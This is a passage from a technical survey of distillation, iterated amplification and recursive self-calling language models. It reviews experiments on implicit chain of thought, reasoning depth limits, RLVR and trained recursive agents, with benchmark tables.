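| Judge | Agreement with people, same collection | Verdicts that changed with the order, same collection | Agreement with people, MT-bench | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one call | 32.0% | 56.7% | 28.1% | 4 |
| Llama, branch-solve-merge | 49.1% | 30.4% | 64.5% | about 2,100 |
| Llama after distillation, one call | 58.4% | 12.2% | 72.4% | 4 |
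| GPT-4, one call | 44.7% | 35.5% | 68.1% | 4 |

After training, a single call to the model agreed with people more often than branch-solve-merge, the procedure it had learned from. The filter probably explains much of this, because branch-solve-merge often changed its verdict when the order of the replies changed, and the filter kept those cases out of the training data. Shin and colleagues got a similar benefit by leaving out sums that their method was bound to get wrong.

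A simpler task shows how much of such a gain comes from the slow procedure. The model had to join the last letters of several words, and the procedure was to rephrase the question before answering it. A single call was right 30.0% of the time, and the procedure was right 44.5% of the time. Training on the procedure's answers raised a single call's accuracy to 98.0%, or to 87.5% without filtering the answers for consistency. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised it to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not require the slow procedure.

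Distilling chain of thought gave the opposite result on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Yu and colleagues had the model write ten solutions to each training problem and took the majority answer, producing 7,461 question-answer pairs, 56.8% of them correct. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 52.8% of the test problems. After training on the pairs, it solved 7.1% without steps, slightly fewer than the 7.6% that the original model solved when its prompt included eight examples of direct answers.

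Yu and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs a different kind of reasoning from their other tasks. The structure of the problems supports this. Branch-solve-merge judges its criteria independently and averages the results, so a model can come close to its verdict from a good overall impression. In a word problem, each step needs the number from the step before, so a rough impression of the answer is useless. The small training set may also have contributed to the result, as experiments with far more examples suggest.

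### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had much more success by keeping the steps in the training data at first. For example, their model first learned to multiply 12 by 34 by writing 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. They then repeatedly deleted the first few remaining tokens of the steps from the training examples and continued training, until only the question and the answer remained.

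GPT-2 Small, an old model with only twelve layers, was trained this way. When it wrote out the steps, it multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, using 246 tokens for the steps. Without the steps, it was 99% accurate and about eleven times faster. The same model scored 0% when trained on questions and answers alone. The model trained to leave out the steps still wrote the product one digit at a time, starting from the last, so it ran its twelve layers once for each of the 17 or 18 digits.

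In one variant, the written steps formed a tree. For nine-digit numbers, the model multiplied one number by each digit of the other, then added the nine products in pairs, added those sums in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after four levels of addition. After the deletions, the model gave the right product in one call for 95% of nine-digit problems, so on these problems the call's effective depth was close to that of the tree. The method failed with eleven-digit numbers.

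The results on GSM8K were weaker. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Writing the steps | Steps removed gradually | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion weights | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 68 | 51 | 38 |

Gradual removal was more accurate than training on answers alone in every row, although by only three points for Phi-3, and it was never as accurate as writing out the steps. The 7,461 examples in Yu and colleagues' failed experiment were probably too few. Mistral has a tenth as many weights as their Llama model, yet the last column shows that it learned to solve 38% of the problems from answers alone when Deng and colleagues trained it on about 378,000 examples, some fifty times as many. The two experiments differ in other ways too.

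Gradually removing the written steps is fragile, and it is slow because each deletion requires more training. On seven-digit multiplication, deleting eight tokens per pass through the data worked, but deleting sixteen failed, as did deleting from the end of the steps instead of the beginning. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model could not manage with all its steps removed, but with only some removed it kept more than 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

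Iterated amplification as tested in 2018 did not use intermediate steps in this way, because the agent trained only on final answers. But the coordinator's subquestions and subanswers are written down at some point, so a developer could train the agent to reproduce them and then gradually delete them. The agent would then start from the steps the tree uses to reach the answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted the agent to be free to find a better method, and this training might limit that freedom.

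Later work has mostly replaced the written steps with hidden ones instead of removing them. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model feeds its own internal numbers back in as the next input, in place of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes such methods by how much guidance they get in training. Coconut learns from final answers, CODI learns from whole worked solutions, and SIM-CoT adds guidance for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports higher accuracy than other methods of this kind on word problems and two-step questions, and faster answers than a written chain of thought. It also found that giving Coconut more hidden steps improved its accuracy modestly, but brought the time per answer close to that of writing the steps out. Because hidden steps also take computation, these methods are weaker evidence than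 Deng and colleagues' work that an agent can take over a tree's work with a fixed amount of computation per call.

### How many steps fit into one answer

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can carry out without written reasoning. They used a map in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is told which points are linked and which branch end is the target, and must name the first point on the way there. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch, so the model has to trace the whole route before it answers. The researchers could set the exact number of steps by changing the length of the branches.

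| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Most steps managed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, hidden reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

A depth counts here if accuracy is detectably above guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's (March 2026) seven steps don't mean that it answers seven-step puzzles reliably. Further training might have raised its figure, but OpenAI did not offer it for that model. Still, GPT-4o is enormously larger than the small transformer and reached only two more steps. Larger models mainly gained the ability to handle more branches.

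The models had more trouble discovering a method than carrying it out. Large models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could then solve some puzzles of up to eight steps. Models that Xu and colleagues allowed to write out the steps learned twenty-step puzzles within twenty updates of their weights. With the written steps gradually deleted, as Deng and colleagues had done, the small transformer reached six steps on maps with two branches. Xu and colleagues report that small transformers had reached at least fifteen steps in an earlier experiment that mixed easy and hard puzzles in training.

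This is a good argument for distilling in rounds. A single large amplification would train the agent on answers from a deep tree, and the agent may learn nothing from them if it can't already do part of the task. Iterated amplification presents easier questions first, and the 2018 experiment kept every depth in the training mix. Xu and colleagues withheld this help because they wanted to know what models discover without it, so their ceiling of five to seven steps doesn't estimate how far iterated amplification could go.

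Ordinary training on text seems to produce very little of this ability by itself. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on what it calls arguably the simplest two-step question, which requires following a link in the text and then finding the right birth year. Most models scored close to guessing. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Models with several alternative network designs did not perform the two steps reliably either.

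An agent that has learned one depth may also fail at the next. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026) tested transformers on expressions nested more deeply than those in their training data, such as brackets within brackets. Their accuracy fell quickly as nesting increased, even when they did well on longer expressions with no extra nesting. The paper's remedy uses one model to find a part that is ready to solve and another to replace it with its value, repeating until nothing is left to solve. This works better at new depths by running the steps when the question arrives, so it increases executed depth but not effective depth.

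### Repeating the cycle

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) ran many rounds of decomposition and distillation on addition. Their title is a comparison between written reasoning and the search in AlphaZero, since both turn a model's first guess into a better answer that the model can then learn from.

The model, which had 582 million weights, first learned from correct sums of up to six digits both to answer directly and to shorten a sum by one digit. Given 141 + 123, it added the last digits to get 4, which left 14 + 12. In each later round it faced sums one digit longer than any it had practised. It shortened each sum five times, one digit at a time, answered the remaining sum directly after each shortening, and took the majority of the five results. The example was discarded unless the model also got the same total for a + b and b +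 a. The model was then trained to give the surviving answers in one call.

After 22 such rounds, the model could add numbers of up to 29 digits in one call with at least 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 digits, and 2% at 34 digits. The training ran for more rounds than the twelve that Shin and colleagues ran, and it used no correct answers from outside after the first phase.

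However, the tree in this experiment has only one branch, because each sum leads to one shorter sum. A 28-digit problem therefore needs 22 shortenings to get back to six digits. Running all 22 would take little computation, while Zhang and Parkes acknowledge that their training takes a great deal. The experiment is evidence that distillation can be repeated, but it can't show the exponential saving that makes distillation attractive.

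It also ended because errors compounded from round to round, which Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching". The vote and the swapped sums delayed this but did not prevent it. They suggest that a larger model or a stricter check might have gone further.

Other models have improved without splitting problems into parts. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues started with small transformers trained on correct answers to easy problems. In each round, the current model answered 50,000 slightly harder problems, and the next model trained on those answers together with the earlier data. Because no coordinator splits the problems, a model that has learned ten-digit sums must get eleven-digit sums right often enough for the loop to work. In iterated amplification, the current agent may be unable to answer the harder question,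 as long as it can answer the parts.

When the digits were written in reverse order, which makes carrying easier, the model progressed from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers without any filtering of its answers. With digits in the usual order, its accuracy fell after a few rounds. Once Lee and colleagues discarded suspiciously short answers, the model exceeded 98% accuracy on numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. Shin and colleagues had reached only nine digits with a similar method. The difference may be due to the starting points, since Lee and colleagues began with two million correct sums of up to ten digits.

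Multiplication and mazes needed a stronger filter. For multiplication, where the models wrote out their steps, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of five- and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers they agreed on were right. Voting among copies of one agent can't remove a mistake the agent has learned. Separately trained models seem to learn different mistakes, at least on this task, so iterated amplification could also filter answers by agreement among several agents, though this would take several times as much training. In mazes, where three models had to agree, training progressed from routes of nine moves to routes of thirty, whereas training without the filter collapsed.

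All of these filters test whether answers agree with one another. With a maze, a program can also check an answer directly by following the proposed route and confirming that every move is allowed, that the route ends in the right place and that it never visits a point twice. The mazes have no loops, so a route that passes is the shortest one, and checking it takes far less work than finding it.

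### Training against an outside check

Developers of language models now rely heavily on this kind of direct test. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought. A program then checks the results, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. If three of sixteen attempts pass, training changes the weights to make the reasoning in those three more likely and the reasoning in the other thirteen less likely. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

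Wei Dai, who has long taken part in debates about AI safety, asked online what this means for iterated amplification. He had the impression that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, do not reason well enough for amplification to raise their abilities without limit, and that companies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for that reason. He wondered whether the fault lay in the models or in human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked. He also raised the possibility that it lay in reasoning itself, so that no reasoner could improve indefinitely by iteration alone.

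One reply blamed a mixture of these causes. It called the models' weaknesses fixable but argued that HCH would run short of evidence, because reasoning can't replace facts that nobody has observed, and observing a fact often takes far less computation than deducing it. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until no amount of reasoning can recover the forecast.

The same reply pointed out that much of the recent progress comes from finding a solution slowly and then training the model to find it faster. On this view, RLVR already contains a version of amplification and distillation, in which many attempts and a check replace the coordinator. Another participant agreed but thought this had limits. A model needs a good sense of which approaches are promising before it can search a large space of solutions, and training on the checkable examples available online might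 improve that sense only somewhat beyond the human range.

RLVR is partly comparable to distillation. After RLVR, a model may solve on its first attempt a problem that used to take it a hundred attempts, so one call replaces many. But the model still writes out its reasoning, and nothing in the basic method keeps that text short, so each call can take more compute. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, training on checked answers mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

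Wei Dai's inference from the companies' choice is weaker, because companies would have reason to prefer RLVR even if amplification had no ceiling. RLVR needs no method of splitting questions and gives a clear measure of progress. Published tests of the full loop have covered only small or narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence about where such a ceiling would lie for a strong model.

An outside check, such as the result of a game in AlphaGo Zero's training, can catch mistakes that HCH cannot. The people in HCH can compare answers in the ways that Zhang and Parkes used, but they will miss a mistake they all share. A program that tests the answer directly will catch it. A perfect check would also stop errors from compounding between rounds, because no wrong answer would enter the training data.

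The check, however, can only select from what the model produces. If one attempt in a hundred is right, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. If one in a million is right, a hundred attempts have a 0.01% chance, and the model usually has nothing to learn from. Decomposition can help in this case by assembling an answer from parts the model often gets right. The two methods could work together on a long proof, with a coordinator that splits it into lemmas and a program that checks each one.

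For other questions, such as which of two transit plans is better, no one can write a program to check the answer, so the coordinator has to judge it.

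## Language models that call themselves when they answer

A developer with enough compute to run a tree of calls can skip distillation and use a system in which a model calls itself. Many of these systems use a released model without further training. In others, researchers have trained the model to split questions and make calls, but the system still has to run the tree for every answer.

### Ought's recipe

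The simplest version is a short program in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a tutorial on combining calls to language models. Its example question is about the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. At depth 0, the model answers the question directly. At depth 1, it writes some subquestions, answers each in a separate call, and then answers the original question with the subquestions and their answers listed above it as background. At depth 2, each subquestion gets subquestions of its own. A number in the program sets how deep the recursion runs.

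The same model acts as both the coordinator and the agent. Every question above the lowest level takes two calls of its own, one to write subquestions and one to answer the question using the answers to them. If the model always writes four subquestions, an answer takes one call at depth 0, six at depth 1, 26 at depth 2 and about 1.7 million at depth 10. The weights never change, so asking about creatine again takes just as many calls.

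Ought sets exercises that point to the recipe's weaknesses. A copy sees its subquestion but not the question it is meant to help with, so it may not know what "How large was the effect?" refers to. The program also answers all the subquestions at the same time, so one answer can't suggest the next question. In the last exercise, Ought has the reader let the model decide when to stop splitting, and asks for the resulting "effective depth", meaning the number of levels the model chooses to run, or executed depth. The recipe is a teaching example, and Ought doesn't measure whether deeper settings give better answers.

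### A prompt the model reads through code

Ought's recipe assumes that the question fits in the model's context. Many practical tasks come with far more text than that, and models often do badly on long texts well before they reach the limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the long text outside the model and let the model work on it by writing programs:

1. The system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only the prompt's length, its first few words and instructions for reading more.
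2. The model writes code, which can print a passage, search for a word or cut the text into pieces. The code can also send any piece, with a question about it, to another copy of the model.
3. The system runs the code, keeps the results in the session and shows the model only a short extract of anything printed.
4. The model writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it marks a result as final.

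One of their benchmarks, OOLONG, shows why it helps to make calls from code. The prompt is a long list of short questions, such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?", and each belongs to a category such as "entity" or "abbreviation". The task might be to find which of two categories is more common. A keyword search can't do this, because the categories are not written in the text. But a few lines of code can send the list to copies of the model in small batches, collect the categories and count them exactly. In Ought's recipe, the model would have to write each subquestion itself and count the answers by reading them.

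At a maximum depth of 0, the model can write code but can't call copies. At 1, the default, the copies are ordinary model calls that answer directly. At 2 or more, each copy gets a Python session and can make calls of its own. The model may run fewer levels than the maximum. In the tests with GPT-5 (August 2025), the calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so that system did not strictly call itself.

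Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large codebases. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered across several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list as OOLONG but has questions about pairs of entries, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. The table gives scores out of 100.

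| Model and setting | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
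| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gets most of its improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus at depth 0, so that improvement comes from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored even higher on BrowseComp-Plus (94.0) when it could keep the text in a file, but it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Calls to copies are most useful when the model has to understand nearly every line.

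GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose with each extra level of depth, though that benchmark has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, which has 50, its score rose from 56 at depth 1 to 58 at depth 3, a difference of about one question. Qwen3-Coder's average over the four benchmarks fell from about 43 at depth 1 to 41 at depth 3, despite a large gain on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble with depth to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder often makes syntax errors, and at depth 2 the copies it calls write code too, so their errors also spoil the answers they return.

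### What an answer costs

On OOLONG, an answer cost $0.14 on average with GPT-5 alone and $0.43 at depth 1. On OOLONG-Pairs, the averages were $0.16 and $0.33. On BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5 alone can't read the text, an answer at depth 1 cost $0.99. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5-mini could read all the documents, the reading alone would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

Costs vary widely from one question to the next. The median run of the system cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few long runs, in which the system had trouble finding an answer, raised its average cost above that median. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The basic design does not limit the number of calls.

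How the model splits a problem also matters. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked parts, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the system at depth 1 solved 50.6%. The gain came mostly from logic and chess. The score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the system beat the model alone in all five subjects and solved 65.6% overall. The hints didn't change what a call could do, so poor splitting must have caused much of the loss.

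### Wang's reproduction

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two openly available models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It also added a test at depth 2, which the original version of the earlier paper had left for later. The two tasks were S-NIAH, which requires finding a single phrase or number hidden in a long, unrelated text, and OOLONG. The table gives the scores.

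| Setting | DeepSeek, hidden phrase | Kimi, hidden phrase | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Running time rose much more steeply than any score. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find a hidden phrase alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2. Token use jumped once the models could call copies of themselves, but it did not always keep rising with depth. DeepSeek used about 25,200 tokens per hidden phrase at depth 1 and 20,100 at depth 2. Wang suggests that some runs failed early and that others spent their time in loops that produced little text.

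The logs contain some strange failures. When asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which nuclear physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. On an OOLONG question, also at depth 2, it spent over twelve minutes labelling the entries, counting them and rechecking its results, then returned an essay instead of the short answer requested. At both depth 1 and depth 2, Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself.

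Wang's data only weakly support the paper's conclusion that one level of calls helps with complex tasks and a second makes models "overthink". Wang ran each setting once on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is also misleading. By Wang's account, the model found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so the rise to 42.1 may reflect formatting more than reasoning. Kimi, which followed the format when working alone, did worse with calls at both depths. Wang's OOLONG texts were at most half as long as those in the original tests, so delegation had less room to help.

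GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs show that a second and third level of calls can help. Whether they do depends on how reliable each copy is and how much the task needs the extra levels, as the error bound for trees would suggest. Researchers have tried to make the copies more reliable by training models to call themselves.

### Training a model to run the tree

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs in which Qwen3-Coder, a model with sixty times as many weights, had written the code and Qwen3-8B had answered the calls. The tasks in those runs were unrelated to the four benchmarks. The training concentrated on the top of the tree, where the model must inspect the prompt and decide what to send to the copies. This training raised Qwen3-8B's scores by a median of 28%, and the trained model finished more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

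Machine learning researchers would also call this distillation, since a small model learns from a large one. But distillation in iterated amplification leaves the intermediate steps out of the training examples, whereas here the examples consist of those steps and the model learns to carry them out. Given an OOLONG list, the trained model still sends every batch to a copy, and does so again for the next question about the same list. Training makes the model better at coordinating these calls, but it doesn't turn the tree's executed depth into effective depth, because the model is never trained to give the tree's answer in a single call.

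### Puzzles and Go positions

Yang and colleagues, whose theorems on recursion depth appeared earlier, also trained models to search by calling copies of themselves. Their first task was satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a set of conditions can be made true or false so that every condition holds. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not C". The model calls a copy to try the case where A is true. The second condition then requires C to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the copy returns "no". The model calls another copy to try the case where A is false, and this copy finds that all three conditions hold when B is true and C is false.

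Each call fixes one more variable, so the calls can nest almost as deep as the number of variables. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, was trained on the steps of a standard search algorithm for puzzles with up to 30 conditions and 15 variables. On 100 new puzzles at each level of difficulty, it correctly answered 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions. GPT-4o scored 48.8% on the hard puzzles and Qwen3-235B scored 51.4%, about as well as guessing.

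The 64% is better than the 50% expected from guessing, though with 100 puzzles the margin of error is about nine points either way. The larger models had no training on these puzzles, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of recursion from that of training.

The Go experiment is better controlled. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of a tiny transformer, with 3.18 million weights, to decide whether the player to move could force a win on a 4×4 board. An exact solver supplied the correct search for every position. One model wrote its whole search as a single chain of thought. Another used PENCIL, a method that erases finished reasoning and keeps only a summary. The third called a copy of itself for each position it needed to examine and got back only "win" or "lose".

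| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search reproduced, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search reproduced, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct verdict, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct verdict with a valid search, familiar lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at one time | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

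The models differed most on searches longer than those in training. The recursive model still reproduced the whole search for more than a third of these positions, while the chain-of-thought model almost never did.

Much of this difference would not show in the verdicts alone. On familiar lengths, all three models gave the right verdict at least 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues then replayed each search to check that every move was legal, every copy returned the right result and each verdict followed from the results below it. Under this check, the chain-of-thought model's score fell by 15 points, so about one in six of its correct verdicts came with an invalid search.

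Recursion reduces how much text the model has to read at once, but it doesn't shorten the search, so the total number of tokens written still grows rapidly with the size of the problem. All three models write out a search before giving a verdict. To test distillation, one would train the same transformer only on positions and verdicts and ask for the verdict in one call.

Yang and colleagues think separate contexts help reliability in one way. When a copy returns its answer, the system discards the copy's reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning can't confuse the other copies. But if the answer itself is wrong, it still reaches the parent.

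### Why isolation helps with longer problems

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study why the recursive model handles unfamiliar lengths better. Despite the title, their models have no Python session and use the same simple calls and returns as the Go model. The task is to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

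The paper compares two six-layer transformers trained on the same calculations. One received the whole calculation so far, as a chain of thought, and the other received only the part it was working on. With enough training data, both were almost perfect on new expressions like those in training. The paper also proves that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights.

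The recursive model handled longer calculations much better than the chain-of-thought model. The training examples took at most 595 tokens to work out. The chain-of-thought model was right 79.0% of the time on examples up to 25% longer than that, but only 24.5% of the time on those 25% to 50% longer. Beyond twice the training length it was right about 10% of the time, roughly the same as guessing a digit. The recursive model was right 98.6% of the time at 2 to 2.5 times the training length and 76.4% of the time beyond five times. It also stayed accurate when the calls were nested more deeply than in training.

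Their explanation is that a model with everything in its context can learn a rule that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere. To test this, they built training sets with a planted shortcut. In one, a number returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on new examples of that kind. When they broke the link between the number and the answer, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which didn't have that number in its context when it produced its final answer, scored 87.3%. Across six planted shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model got at most 14.7% right once the shortcut stopped working, while the recursive model got at least 86.0% right.

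The advantage comes from giving each call only its own subproblem, and it lasts as long as the subproblems resemble those the model was trained on. The recursive model's accuracy dropped on the longest calculations because some contexts were longer than any in its training. The experiment also favours this approach because each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a copy in Ought's recipe may need to know why someone is asking.

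### Learning to delegate by trial and error

In those experiments, an exact program showed the model how to split each problem. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use reinforcement learning instead, so the model has to find useful splits itself. One set of weights runs every node, and each node gets a reward based on two things: whether it completed its own task, and what share of the copies it called completed theirs. If s is the node's own success, from 0 to 1, and c is the average success of its copies, the reward is

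R = s + λc.

With λ set to 0.4, a node gets a reward of 1.2 if it succeeds but one of its two copies fails, and 0.4 if it fails but both copies succeed. Because the reward uses the average, a node can't collect more just by making more calls. The extra term encourages models that rarely delegate to do so more often, and Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero when the untrained model already delegated enough.

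Their clearest test of depth is TextCraft-Synth, a game in which the player makes an item from ingredients that may have to be made first. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on items that needed four to six stages, then tested it on items that needed seven to nine. They allowed at most six levels of calls in training and twelve in testing. The trained model delegated up to ten levels deep and solved much harder tasks than those it had trained on. When parts of a task could run at the same time, it finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent.

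This is a striking improvement on Wang's two models, which did no better with a second level of calls than with one. But a crafting recipe already lists the parts of the task, and a program can check whether the player has made each item. There was no such program for a benchmark based on long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, so another language model had to judge the copies' work. Gandhi and colleagues limited the tree for that benchmark to two levels of calls.

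In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model judge its own copies. Before a node delegates a task, it writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, which it can't change afterwards. For example, the criteria for making planks might be having enough planks, with a weight of 0.7, and leaving the other supplies untouched, with a weight of 0.3. A copy that makes enough planks but uses up other supplies would score 0.7, whereas a pass/fail test would give it the same result as a flawless attempt.

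Criteria from an untrained model were of little use. Lyu and colleagues therefore had the model attempt the same subtask several times, checked the results with a program or a separate judge, and rewarded criteria that ranked the successful attempts above the failures. Calls can also earn a reward for useful splitting, but only if the main task succeeds. This reward equals the share of nodes at the tree's lowest level that lie below the call. If there are four nodes at that level and three lie below one call, that call earns 0.75.

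The method beat earlier ways of training such agents by an average of 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 points on a second text game. Lyu and colleagues found that learning to write better criteria also made the model better at the subtasks, so training seems to improve the individual nodes as well as the way they work together. But the system still runs the tree. Using the criteria to choose among several attempts at a subtask added another 2.43 points on the second game, but it also makes each answer take more computation. The method also depends on outside checks for the main task and for training the criteria.

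### Training with invented subanswers

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), a later paper from the group behind Recursive Language Models, trains a model to split tasks almost separately from the work on the pieces. The training started with Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5.5 designed practice tasks that called for the same kinds of program as eight difficult benchmarks but had different content. For three of the benchmarks, the system returned ready-made answers to the calls in the practice tasks instead of sending them to a model, so the model at the top could learn what to ask without any model doing the work below. The training data consisted of 8,015 runs by the model at the top and 1,465 by the copies it called.

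The table compares the resulting model, RLM-27B, with the original in the same system at depth 1, averaged over the eight benchmarks.

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Runs that called at least one copy | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Rounds of writing code | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Calls to copies | 87 | 99 |
| Tokens read and written | about 721,000 | about 385,000 |

Before training, the model never called copies of itself in more than half of its runs, so those runs had an executed depth of 0 even though the setting allowed 1. After training, it nearly always called copies. It also used about half as many tokens, mainly because the top-level model read less itself. Still, an average answer took about 99 calls and 385,000 tokens, and the next question would need its own calls and tokens.

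The improvement depended on practice tasks tailored to the benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on shorter tasks of other kinds, the average score rose by only 2.4 points, to 48.5. The coordinator may therefore need training on each kind of split, much as distillation has to cover each kind of question.

In this later paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested deeper calls. They picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and put four of them in a row, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. If success on each task were independent, the model would solve all four about 90% of the time. Working through them in one growing context, it solved all four 55.2% of the time. A hint to solve one task and hand the rest to a copy of itself lowered the success rate to 47.2%. After further training to do this, with each copy solving one task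 and calling another for the rest, the rate reached 77.5%.

The executed depth here is 3, but each node calls only one copy of the model, so the tree is a chain of four nodes and takes little compute to run. The same training did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which solved the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time. Its rate of solving all four fell from 19.3% to 9.9%.

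## What results without distillation can show

A self-calling system with fixed weights can show whether a tree of calls answers better than one call. Iterated amplification needs that gain, because otherwise training a model on the tree's answers wouldn't improve it. But no model in such a system is trained on those answers, and the system has to run the tree again for every question. Its results therefore can't show that training lets a single call achieve the same gain, or that the compute per call stays constant as its effective depth grows.

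| Part of the claim | What inference-only results can show |
|---|---|
| Gain | Whether one level of calls beats a single call |
| Transfer | Nothing, because no model trains on the tree's answers |
| Repetition | What a further round would give if training were exact |
| Fixed cost | Nothing about a trained agent, only the price of running the tree |

The evidence mostly suggests that calls improve performance, though the effect depends on the model and the task. In Zhang and colleagues' system, one level of calls added 20 points to GPT-5's score on OOLONG, but in Wang's test Kimi did worse with calls than without them.

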